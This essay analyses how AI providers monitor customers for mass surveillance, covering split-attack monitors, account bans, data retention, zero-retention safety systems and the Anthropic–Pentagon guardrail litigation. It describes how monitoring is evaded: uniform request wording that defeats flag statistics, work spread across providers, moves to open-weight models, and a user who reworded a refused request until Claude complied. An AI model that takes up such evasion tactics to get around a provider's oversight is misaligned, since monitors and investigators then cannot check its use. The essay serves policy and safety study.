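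Researchers tested a monitoring system by hiding divided attacks among harmless conversations, with a hundred harmless conversations for each harmful one. The system caught 65.8 percent of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1.47 percent of the harmless conversations. At the same false-flag rate, an ordinary monitor that read one conversation at a time caught 55 percent. The researchers found that this gain shrinks when harmless traffic becomes very large, and they state that the method does not solve the problem.

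The method also depends on the requests in a project resembling each other. In the protest project, a request to translate a post looks more like other customers' translation requests than like the analyst's later request for a ranking. The profiles would be easier to group, because the agency would send almost the same request for every marcher. This supports Barak's view that the scale of mass surveillance makes it easier to catch. But sales software also sends thousands of nearly identical requests about individual people, so the provider could use repetition to find requests worth investigating but could not tell from repetition alone whether they were surveillance.

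An agency should be easier to monitor than a criminal group in one respect. It signs a contract, and its analysts may all use one customer account, so the provider can examine their requests together if it keeps them long enough. But a contractor's requests might come from a different account, and the provider would not see any matching that analysts did in their own database.

An AI company also can't see what its users send to a competitor. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that the groups OpenAI investigates may use different models at different points in their work. If one company's model extracts the names and another's writes the profiles, each company can read everything it receives and still find only permitted requests.

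Providers could close this gap by comparing records with each other, but they would have to share the requests of many customers who had done nothing wrong. Pramod and colleagues describe even a single provider's monitor as "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions".

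## What providers can detect by monitoring customers

A provider can review the requests an agency sends to the provider's models, but not those it sends to a competitor's. Suppose the agency in the protest example asked for translations on Monday, a table on Tuesday and two hundred profiles by Friday. An investigator reading the week's requests together could work out what the agency was building. OpenAI and Anthropic have both closed accounts over surveillance after investigating what their users were doing.

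### From a flag to a ban

According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, the company gets leads from detection software, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources. Investigators review the activity, try to identify who is behind it and ban the accounts involved. The company then uses what they learned to improve its defenses.

Investigators can only review what the provider has kept. By default, OpenAI keeps logs from its developer interface for up to 30 days, and these may include requests, answers and classifier results. Since June 2026, Anthropic has required 30 days of retention for its most capable models, including Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee can read the retained conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can read them for reasons such as an automated flag, and the system records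 each access in a log the reviewers cannot alter. After 30 days, Anthropic deletes the conversations unless its systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them. If an agency extracted names in June and ordered profiles in August, the logs might never contain both sets of requests at once.

Investigators also need to know who the customer is, and for ordinary accounts they often have to infer it. OpenAI traced one group of surveillance accounts to China partly because its members wrote in Chinese and worked mainland business hours, and it suspected that several people had shared one of the accounts. Even verifying a customer's identity may not reveal who is using the service. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organizations.

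A government contract removes most of this uncertainty, because the provider knows which agency it is dealing with. But the provider still doesn't know whether the people in the agency's data are foreign suspects or protesters.

Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Users filed 52,000 appeals, and Anthropic reversed 1,700 bans, or about 3 percent of those appealed. The figures cover every kind of violation, including use from unsupported countries, and do not show how many bans were for surveillance.

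### What the surveillance bans stopped

In February 2025, OpenAI banned the accounts behind Operation "Peer Review", whose users had asked ChatGPT to write sales pitches for a tool they called the Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant. According to the pitches, the tool searched posts on X, Facebook, Telegram and other platforms for calls to attend demonstrations about human rights in China, and passed the results to Chinese authorities. The users also had ChatGPT proofread claims that their findings had reached Chinese embassies and intelligence agents monitoring protests in the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom. OpenAI could not verify the descriptions.

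One account used ChatGPT to debug code that appeared to run the tool. The code most often specified Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, for the analysis. The ban ended ChatGPT's help with debugging, translation and sales material, but it did not remove the code ChatGPT had already corrected or affect copies of Llama running elsewhere. OpenAI could not see whether, how or where anyone had deployed the code.

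Later cases were similar. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes a user who wanted promotional material and project plans for a social media "probe". Another wanted a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records and warn when "high-risk" people linked to the Uyghur minority were traveling. Neither asked ChatGPT to do the monitoring itself, and OpenAI could not tell whether any government had used the systems. In OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026), users connecting through VPNs, which hide their location, asked for a system that would collect posts by "key persons" and send alerts about them. ChatGPT gave general advice on storing and managing the data but no ideas for collecting it.

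The operations that Anthropic disrupted between January and July 2026 went further, and the timing of the bans mattered a great deal. In June, Anthropic banned an account that was building a commercial platform to profile social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf. The user gave Claude about 25 posts at a time and had it estimate each author's location, demographic group and political leanings. The platform was still a pilot, and Anthropic found no evidence that anyone had used its later stages against real targets.

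Anthropic banned one customer too late to stop surveillance in Mali. The customer, a consultant probably working with the state intelligence service, used Claude to build a platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards and can produce a dossier on any phone number. The consultant had the warrant requirement removed from the part that writes the dossiers. Closing the account disrupted further software development, but the intelligence service had already installed the platform on its own premises, where it runs on local models.

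Jacob Klein, who heads threat intelligence at Anthropic, said in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) that some users switch to open-source models when safeguards or enforcement become too much trouble. Companies that share leads can make it harder for users to move between commercial models. A tip from OpenAI about a returning offender helped Anthropic find an account producing political propaganda in Kenya.

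One of the Chinese cases closely resembles the protest project. A local state security bureau used Claude to write daily briefings on overseas activists and asked it for the gathering point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. In a linked case, Claude refused to produce a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the Chinese state's term for suppressing unrest. The user reworded the request and obtained guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for "control". Anthropic acknowledges that in another case Claude complied across many sessions without intervention.

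Anthropic also banned 16 accounts linked to two Iranian security units. Claude had refused their explicit requests for profiling but helped with many requests for surveillance software. Each refusal is useful evidence when a provider reviews an account. If a customer is refused a dossier and then asks for software to produce one, the provider learns more from the two requests together than from either alone.

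Many of these users were open about what they were doing. Some of the Chinese users told Claude to act as an analyst serving the state, and one mentioned working as an information security officer for the government. An agency that expected its provider to look for such clues would leave them out. OpenAI reports that a meaningful share of the malicious activity it finds falls into a "gray zone" of requests that could equally be innocent, such as translating text or modifying code. It therefore looks for patterns of behavior across requests.

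These reports show that account review can find surveillance programs that refusals failed to stop. They cannot show what share of these programs it finds, because nobody knows how many the companies missed.

### The argument from volume

Boaz Barak argues that a safety stack can prevent mass surveillance without being perfect. His argument is much stronger for account review than for blocking individual requests. An agency that monitors a population has to get past a guardrail thousands of times, while someone seeking instructions for a weapon may need to do so only once. A single flag could lead the provider to investigate the agency's whole account.

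If a guardrail flags each request with probability p, and the flags are independent of each other, then the chance of at least one flag in n requests is:

P(at least one flag) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the guardrail flags only 0.1 percent of the agency's prohibited requests, the provider should still expect about ten flags over 10,000 such requests. The chance of at least one flag is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.995 percent. A project of only 100 requests would have a 9.5 percent chance of triggering any. The guardrail is therefore most likely to flag the largest programs, which are the main target of a ban on mass surveillance.

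Barak also expects guardrails against surveillance to improve. He writes in Windows on Theory that AI researchers are good at measuring and optimizing quantities, so tests for this kind of misuse would give them something to work on. He concedes that safeguards for unfamiliar applications will be hard to build, especially when the work requires security clearances, and considers it essential to start with the least risky and most familiar uses. He is confident that researchers can solve the problem given enough time, but is less sure they will have enough.

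The 99.995 percent figure depends on the flags being independent, which they would not be if the agency reused one set of instructions for all 10,000 people. Suppose the filter reacts only to the instructions, and one in every 1,000 possible wordings triggers it. There would then be a 0.1 percent chance of 10,000 flags and a 99.9 percent chance of none. The expected number of flags is still ten, but the chance of at least one falls from 99.995 percent to 0.1 percent. If the agency used twenty unrelated wordings, that chance would still be only about 2 percent.

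Most filters probably fall between these cases, since they also react to the names and posts, which vary. But an agency that automates its work will tend to send more uniform requests, so its surveillance program can grow much larger without giving the filter many more independent chances to catch it.

Lawful customers also send requests in bulk. A sales company that has a model summarize 10,000 potential clients will almost certainly trigger at least one flag if the provider wrongly flags 0.1 percent of lawful requests. One flag therefore can't distinguish the company from the agency, so the provider has to compare how many flags each account receives.

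Suppose the filter flags 0.1 percent of a lawful customer's requests and 0.2 percent of the agency's. Over 10,000 requests from each, the provider should expect 10 flags from the lawful customer and 20 from the agency. The following table shows what happens if the provider reviews every account that reaches a set number of flags, again assuming that each request is flagged independently of the others.

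| Requests per account | Expected flags, lawful | Expected flags, prohibited | Flags that trigger a review | Lawful accounts reviewed | Prohibited accounts reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 8% | 32% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 20 | 16 | 5% | 84% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 200 | 150 | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |

With 1,000 requests per account, chance variation hides most of the difference between accounts that send prohibited requests and accounts that don't. A filter that misclassifies nearly every prohibited request can still separate the two groups almost perfectly once each account has sent 100,000. This is the best version of the argument that volume helps providers detect misuse, and such monitoring could work well against an agency whose requests differ even modestly from ordinary ones.

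A larger volume of requests helps a provider tell two accounts apart only if their requests are flagged at different rates. If the agency's requests look just like the sales company's, both accounts will average the same number of flags for the same number of requests. If the rates differ slightly, so that the agency can expect 11 flags and the company ten, the 16-flag rule would select 9 percent of prohibited accounts and 5 percent of lawful ones. There are also likely to be far more lawful bulk customers than prohibited ones. If there were 1,000 lawful ones, the rule would select about 49 of them for review, and investigators would need to read the requests to find out which of the selected accounts were doing surveillance.

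### When the provider cannot read the requests

Some business customers' contracts let them stop the provider from keeping their requests. Under an arrangement called zero data retention, OpenAI deletes each request and answer after processing, and its staff cannot review them. Banks, hospitals and law firms have good reason to want this, because their requests may contain information they must keep confidential.

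OpenAI's original safety checks for these customers judge each interaction separately. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026), OpenAI acknowledges that harmful intentions often become clear only across several interactions. It previews Private Safety Processing, which uses software to look for patterns across a customer's related requests. The requests stay on the customer's infrastructure. An option still under development would store them on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer controls.

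When the software finds a possible risk, it sends OpenAI a signal giving the type of activity and its severity. OpenAI can use that signal to decide whether to act, but its staff do not see the requests. The customer can investigate the alert and choose to share the relevant material with OpenAI, for example to appeal a decision.

The system could in principle detect that the agency was extracting names, matching phones and writing profiles. But OpenAI could not learn from a "profiling of individuals" label who was being profiled or why. If the agency refused to share the requests, OpenAI would have to either suspend a government customer based on that label alone or let the work continue.

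Anthropic has designed a system for customers who object to its 30-day logs. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the logs can stay in the customer's cloud account. Automated systems analyze recent traffic for serious misuse and send their flags directly to the customer, and no one at Anthropic is required to review them.

That works well when the customer is a bank and a thief has stolen an employee's credentials, because the bank wants to catch the thief. If the agency were the customer, the warning about surveillance would go to the organization doing the surveillance. The system also may not check for surveillance, since the threats Anthropic lists for it are hacking, biological weapons and stolen credentials.

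*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* points out that a promise that employees cannot see customer data leaves open whether the company's software can. Neither company had explained how its software would read the protected data or published its criteria for deciding what was unsafe.

Anthropic's retention rule also leaves out most of its models. It applies to Fable and Mythos, but every surveillance case in the company's September report involved the less capable Haiku, Sonnet or Opus. An organization with zero data retention could use Opus for the same surveillance without leaving 30 days of logs. Extending the rule would be costly. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes a risk report in which Anthropic expected even the existing rule to be unpopular and to put business at risk, especially if competitors did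 not follow.

Providers may see even less when they sell through other companies. Anthropic says that when a customer buys Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, the retained data stays with the cloud company. A provider may also see how a contractor builds a tool but not how the contractor's clients use it. In the Malian case, Anthropic could examine the consultant's requests for software, but the intelligence service produced its dossiers on its own machines.

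Providers have an even harder time monitoring use on classified networks. Barak acknowledges in Windows on Theory that secrecy could make abuse much harder to detect, and that the public might never have learned of the NSA's overreach without Snowden. Anyone reviewing a flagged request would need a security clearance, which is one reason OpenAI's plan to place its own engineers with the military matters. Providers would also get far fewer of the tips from journalists, researchers and other companies that help them find misuse elsewhere.

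### How Microsoft learned about a customer's surveillance

On August 6, 2025, the Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to store phone calls collected through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's standard terms prohibit such surveillance, and the company announced a review on August 15.

*Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025), by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, says the company does not access customers' content in this type of investigation. Its staff instead examined Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. They found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's account, including that Israel's defense ministry had used Azure storage in the Netherlands and Microsoft's AI services. On September 25, Smith announced that Microsoft had disabled specific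 subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services.

Smith credited the Guardian with information that Microsoft could not have obtained without breaking its privacy commitments. Business records had shown what the ministry was buying, but Microsoft needed people outside the company to explain what the purchases were for. Similar records would reveal less about how a customer uses a language model, since a bill for processing text looks the same whether the text describes marchers or hotel guests.

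The unit lost a supplier in the withdrawal but probably kept its archive. The Guardian later reported, as excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, that the unit appeared to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article. Intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the Guardian's request for comment.

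Microsoft acted against a military customer once it had evidence, even though it kept other business with Israel, including cybersecurity work. Other companies may not be willing to do the same. EFF welcomed Microsoft's decision and again asked Google and Amazon how they were keeping their own human rights promises. Neither gave a substantive answer, and Amazon did not acknowledge the request.

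## Who controls the guardrails in military deployments

Microsoft decided on its own to cut off some of a military customer's services. In 2026, the US Department of Defense tried to prevent AI suppliers from limiting its work in that way. Anthropic refused the department's terms, while OpenAI signed a contract and said that technical guardrails would help protect the same limits. Court records and contract documents have since revealed much more about who can change or remove a guardrail once the military is using a model.

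### From the January memo to the ban on Anthropic

On January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy memo that gave the department 180 days to add "any lawful use" language to its contracts for AI services. Such a clause lets the government use a model for any lawful purpose, even if the company's usage policy forbids it. Hegseth also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman interprets this as covering both a model's built-in guardrails and its contract terms. The General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the government, has since proposed a similar clause for civilian agencies. It would prohibit AI systems from refusing to produce data or analysis because of a supplier's policies.

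The department had already made this demand of Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin's ruling on the dispute, describes the negotiations in detail. The department had been using Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers, since March 2025. Its usage policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025, the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but insisted on keeping those two prohibitions.

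Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the two restrictions in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the department. On surveillance, Amodei argued that existing law was not written to address what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. On weapons, he argued that Claude was not reliable enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

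Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to an account that the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on February 27 to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that bars a company's products from sensitive government systems. He also warned that the department might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin found these threats hard to reconcile because they treated the company as both essential and a danger to national security.

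Anthropic publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Department of Defense. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even non-military business. The formal designation followed on March 3. On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreement.

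OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of Hegseth's statement. Sam Altman, its chief executive, later acknowledged that the company had rushed the deal and that it "looked opportunistic and sloppy". After a public backlash, OpenAI added the March language on surveillance. OpenAI said it had asked the department to offer every AI company the same terms and to try to resolve its dispute with Anthropic.

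Google and xAI, which makes Grok, reached their own agreements for classified networks, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. By early September, 90 percent of the Pentagon's classified AI work had been moved off Anthropic, Constantin (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, also described the first deployments of leading models tuned for military use.

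### What Anthropic could enforce

In a four-page memo justifying the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation if the company felt the department had crossed a red line.

According to evidence that the government did not rebut, Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once it was running on the department's systems. It could not read the department's requests either. Lin's order describes the usage policy for this work as "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce.

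Claude Gov had a monitor that recorded a risk score for each request, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the monitor could not block anything. If the agency in the protest example had used Claude Gov to profile the marchers, Anthropic would have had to learn about it from someone else. The company also lacks visibility into uses other than surveillance. According to The Intercept, when Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he did not know.

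Refusal training, by contrast, is part of the model and stays with it wherever it runs. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic then worked with the government to make the model usable for the agency's mission. On military systems, the department and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before they approve it, so they can reject one that refuses too much. After approval, Anthropic can make a model stricter only by supplying a replacement.

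### Two designations and two rulings

The department had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and a different court reviews designations under each. On March 26, Lin temporarily blocked the designation under one law, along with Trump's wider ban. In April, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, declined to pause the other. The court considered the financial harm to one company "relatively contained" and did not want judges to manage how the military obtained AI during an active conflict, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Anthropic therefore lost access to defense contracts but could keep working with other agencies, as MeriTalk explained. Defense contractors could not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon but could use it elsewhere.

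Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. By then, the government had stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere with a running model. Its lawyers instead warned that the company might secretly "poison" a future version. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would do this and observed that many other suppliers could do the same. She concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for publicly criticizing it. She also held that the law was aimed at covert sabotage and did not cover a company that openly refused a contract term.

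Lin's ruling protected Anthropic's right to refuse a deal and to explain why. It did not oblige the department to accept any company's guardrails, and it gave Anthropic no control over what the military does with AI. Lin wrote that the department was free to choose its AI supplier and could lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic.

On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one, under a broader law. The statute that Lin applied concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage or "subvert" a system, while the D.C. Circuit applied one that concerns "any person" who may "manipulate" a product's design to disrupt its use. In that case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas relied partly on the guardrails themselves. He wrote that Anthropic admits it builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had stopped government users'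 requests more than once.

The appeals court majority concluded that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block work the department considered authorized (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). It also held that the president and the defense secretary must decide "how best to balance the competing risks" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

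The two courts described the same product accurately but emphasized different facts. Lin stressed that Anthropic had no control over a model once it was deployed, while Katsas was concerned with what the company could build into a model beforehand. Under Katsas's reasoning, if a company's guardrail blocks work that the department considers lawful, the department can treat the guardrail as evidence that the supplier is a risk. A filter that prevented surveillance might therefore count against its developer more than one that seldom blocked anything.

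The ruling may not reach that far, because the majority also cited Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term that the department considered essential. Another reason it gave was a dispute over whether Anthropic's restrictions applied to an ongoing operation overseas, which had left the department unsure whether Claude would work as needed. This incident looked less serious in the record before Lin. An Anthropic executive had questioned a software vendor about the use of Claude in an operation, and Amodei then told the department that the company had no objection. A company that accepts "all lawful purposes" and raises no such questions might never face a designation.

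On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, the company argued that the decision exposes American businesses to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticized the court for relying on a dictionary in key parts of the ruling when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat.

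The case was still open in mid-November, according to Krumins and Ligon's (2026) summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the department can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defense work.

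### OpenAI's four protections

OpenAI argues that its agreement protects its red lines better than Anthropic's did because it relies on OpenAI's safety stack, cloud-only deployment, and staff with security clearances as well as contract terms. According to OpenAI, other companies had "reduced or removed their safety guardrails" for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies. The evidence about Claude Gov partly supports this criticism.

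The safety stack is the only safeguard that could stop a request when an analyst makes it. OpenAI runs the stack and can update its classifiers. In the protest example, it might well block a request for a list of dissidents to punish, but it would probably allow most of the extraction, matching and summarizing.

OpenAI has "full discretion" over the stack, so formally the department cannot switch it off. But OpenAI can loosen a filter that blocks too much legitimate work, and it could do the same if an important customer complained. Outsiders would have no way to notice, because researchers can test commercial models but cannot send test requests to a classified network. OpenAI says it can "independently verify" compliance with its red lines, but this makes the seller responsible for checking how its customer uses the system.

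Cloud-only deployment means that the model runs in data centers rather than on equipment in the field. OpenAI relies on this mainly to rule out autonomous weapons, which would need a model on board. It does little to prevent surveillance directly, since an agency can profile people from a data center. OpenAI lists cloud deployment among its reasons for confidence that the military cannot use its models to power autonomous weapons, but not among its reasons for confidence about mass surveillance.

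Keeping the model in the cloud still has an indirect benefit. If the department had its own copy, it could run the model without OpenAI's filters or retrain it to refuse less. The cloud arrangement prevents this for as long as OpenAI controls the part of the cloud where the model runs. The two parties could agree to a different arrangement later, and the public might not find out.

OpenAI's cleared staff could notice things that a classifier would miss. An engineer helping the agency connect its location records to the model might ask why the records came from a protest route. OpenAI says cleared safety researchers will also be involved and help improve the system. But the contract documents The Intercept obtained describe the embedded engineers as helping government employees install and use the technology, including at combatant commands. Engineers in that job depend on good relations with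 the people they might need to report.

The government also decides who holds a clearance and which programs they can see. It could keep an engineer off the protest project without changing the safety stack or breaking the contract. Engineers who learned of abuse could report it inside OpenAI or to the department, but secrecy rules would generally prevent them from telling the public.

The contract itself could deter officials who want to stay within its terms, and it gives OpenAI grounds to object or end the agreement. Whether it covers the protest project depends on the surveillance wording and on who interprets it. The parties can change that wording quickly. They strengthened it in March in response to public pressure, and pressure from the department could lead them to weaken it.

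Outsiders have seen only excerpts of the contract. The version dated February 27 has a section called "System Oversight", which might explain how OpenAI can monitor the department's use, but the government redacted all of it. The documents released for Google and xAI contain no such section, but the comparison is of limited use so far because The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' agreements for classified networks.

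All four protections therefore require outsiders to trust OpenAI, the department or both. They are also not fully independent of each other. The stack stays in place only while the model runs where OpenAI controls it, and the staff can check only the work that the department lets them see.

### A contract version with "minimal refusal rates"

The department has shown interest in models that refuse less. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* describes a contract version, labeled P00003, that the government released in a public records lawsuit. That version lists work on "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". A separate document, signed by both parties on February 6, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded version with the same label.

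OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said the document appeared to be a draft from the department, and that OpenAI had rejected the phrase before signing. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft.

The government gave conflicting accounts. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to look into the matter. Days later, the lawyer said the document was not the final version and promised to provide the correct one, but gave no date. Pentagon spokesperson Jacob Bliss then said the phrase did not appear in any active contract with OpenAI.

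OpenAI and the Pentagon now agree that a draft was put in the wrong file, which is plausible, but neither gave The Intercept the final contract. The February 27 version has the same heading for work on "Mission Models", with all the text beneath it redacted. OpenAI's own explanation still shows that the department asked for such models, which fits Hegseth's instruction to avoid usage constraints.

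Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that the phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards". It could also mean that OpenAI would keep its filters but reduce refusals of legitimate requests. Commercial models refuse some of these requests, as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention discovered, and a military analyst may routinely need to discuss weapons and targets.

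A refusal rate is a poor contractual target because it does not distinguish good refusals from bad ones. Of the agency's 1,000 requests in the earlier example, a guardrail that worked perfectly by OpenAI's standard would refuse 100, and one that worked perfectly by the agency's standard would refuse 10. If a contract rewarded OpenAI for lowering the refusal rate, the 90 disputed refusals would count as defects, and OpenAI might remove them without anyone openly deciding to permit surveillance.

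### When a guardrail blocks a lawful request

OpenAI's contract lets the department use its system for "all lawful purposes", while its safety stack enforces the company's own principles. Tillipman asks which provision controls if the stack blocks a lawful use. The published excerpts do not contain an answer. Suppose the department's lawyers approve the 90 disputed requests and OpenAI's filter blocks them. OpenAI could cite its discretion over the stack, and the department could cite its right to every lawful use.

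OpenAI would have the advantage at first, because a filter prevents the result as soon as it blocks the request. Tillipman considers this a potential strength of technical controls that contract terms lack. Under an ordinary federal contract, a company that disagrees with the government usually has to keep working while it pursues its claim. If it wins, perhaps years later, it usually gets money, but the agency would already have its profiles of the marchers.

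The company might have even less recourse under an "other transaction", a flexible agreement outside the main federal purchasing rules. The only procedures for resolving a dispute are then those the parties negotiated. Much of the reporting suggests that the AI deals take this form, though OpenAI has not said so. If another contractor builds the model into its own platform, the relevant restrictions may be in a separate agreement between the two companies.

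OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the department violated it. Termination would withdraw the whole system but would not undo past misuse. A company may also be unable to leave when it wants to. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that the administration would have used "government powers" to keep Claude if Anthropic had told the military to stop using it before a replacement was ready.

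A technical filter blocks requests just as quickly when it is wrong. An analyst tracing a missile crew may send nearly the same request as one tracing a protester, and even a low rate of false flags could block some requests that soldiers' lives depended on. OpenAI would come under strong pressure to loosen the filter, and for requests like those it probably should. But a filter loosened to allow the tracing of missile crews would also tend to allow the tracing of protesters.

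In the longer term, the department has the stronger position. It can ask OpenAI to change the filter, decline to renew the contract or give the work to a competitor. Tillipman quotes Altman telling employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions." Altman hoped having the best models would make the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them", but he expected at least one competitor, presumably xAI, to offer to do whatever the government wanted.

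OpenAI's ability to keep a guardrail that the department dislikes thus depends on how much the department would lose by switching. For difficult work such as finding new software vulnerabilities, the department might accept the guardrail to keep a better model. It would lose less on the protest project, which a less capable model could also handle, so OpenAI would have the least bargaining power over the kind of work that its surveillance restriction is supposed to prevent.

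### Who should decide

The Pentagon's case rests on democratic authority. When the D.C. Circuit ruled in April, acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company", as MeriTalk reported. Voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic or OpenAI. Joel Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, adds a practical concern in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), arguing that operations become less certain when a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful uses. Michael said Anthropic proposed in December that the department call the company in real time to request an exception to a red line. An officer could reasonably object to making that call during an attack.

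This argument is strongest for battlefield decisions that the law clearly permits, but people disagree about what the law permits in domestic surveillance. Tillipman points out that the government is the first interpreter of "lawful" and often the only one at the time. The department could decide that buying the marchers' phone records is lawful, buy them in secret and never have to defend that decision to a judge. A supplier that accepted every lawful use would in practice be accepting every use the department considers lawful.

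Anthropic wanted explicit prohibitions for this reason. A ban on mass domestic surveillance would still apply even if the department's lawyers approved the project or Congress failed to update privacy law. The department would also know about the restriction before signing and could choose another supplier, rather than discovering during an operation that a model will not perform a task. Anthropic had accepted most of the department's demands, and it maintained that it had never objected to a particular military operation.

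The weakness of this approach was enforcement. In an internal memo that later became public, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safety layer as "safety theater". He had a point about surveillance, since no filter can determine an agency's purpose from the text of its requests. But Anthropic could not read its customer's requests, so it had to rely on the customer to obey its prohibition. Without a way to detect violations, Anthropic's clear rule was not obviously better than a vague rule with some means of detection.

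OpenAI combines the four protections so that one can catch what another misses. If a classifier flags a series of profiles, a cleared researcher might recognize what they are for, and the contract would then give the company a basis for objecting. This is better than relying on any one protection, provided that OpenAI can see the relevant work and is willing to risk its relationship with the military. Anthropic's experience has made that willingness harder to assume. Trade associations for government contractors told Lin's court that their members feared similar treatment, and the later D.C. Circuit decision gave those members more reason to worry.

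Khlaaf objects to the idea that companies and the military should settle this between themselves. She told The Intercept that private corporations were making decisions in warfare that are "ultimately state obligations", including which guardrails should constrain a state's use of force. Her objection resembles the Pentagon's complaint about a corporate veto, but she wants independent assessments of the risks and does not conclude that the department should decide alone. The 2025 contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI call on the companies to forecast the dangers of their own products, which she considers a conflict of interest.

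Khlaaf's objection applies to strict guardrails as well as weak ones. If OpenAI blocked the protest project, the marchers would be safer, but only because of a company decision they could not see or appeal. OpenAI could reverse it the following week in the same way. In March, the department announced plans for a working group on AI capabilities, privacy and national security. According to OpenAI, the group would consist of leaders from the AI labs, the cloud providers and the department.

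## Surveillance that runs without a guarded model

If OpenAI had a filter that blocked every prohibited request and no permitted ones, the agency in the protest example could no longer use GPT to profile the marchers. But it might switch to a rival supplier that had accepted the military's terms, or to one whose models are easier to jailbreak. It could also do without hosted models by using software it already has, running an open-weight model on its own computers, or buying products made for tracking people.

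### Software that outlives the exchange

A model can help write a surveillance program that then runs without it. For the protest project, an analyst might ask for code that searches a table of phone locations for each device that came within 50 meters of a given route between two given times. The code would then find where each device usually spends the night and look up the nearest address. A city planner might want the first two steps to learn how far people travel to a parade, and delivery companies use the third all the time.

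Guardrails can stop this program only while the model is writing it. Afterwards, the agency can enter the route and date of the next march without sending a request to a model. Closing the agency's account would not delete the code. The same problem limited what OpenAI and Anthropic achieved by banning people who were building monitoring tools.

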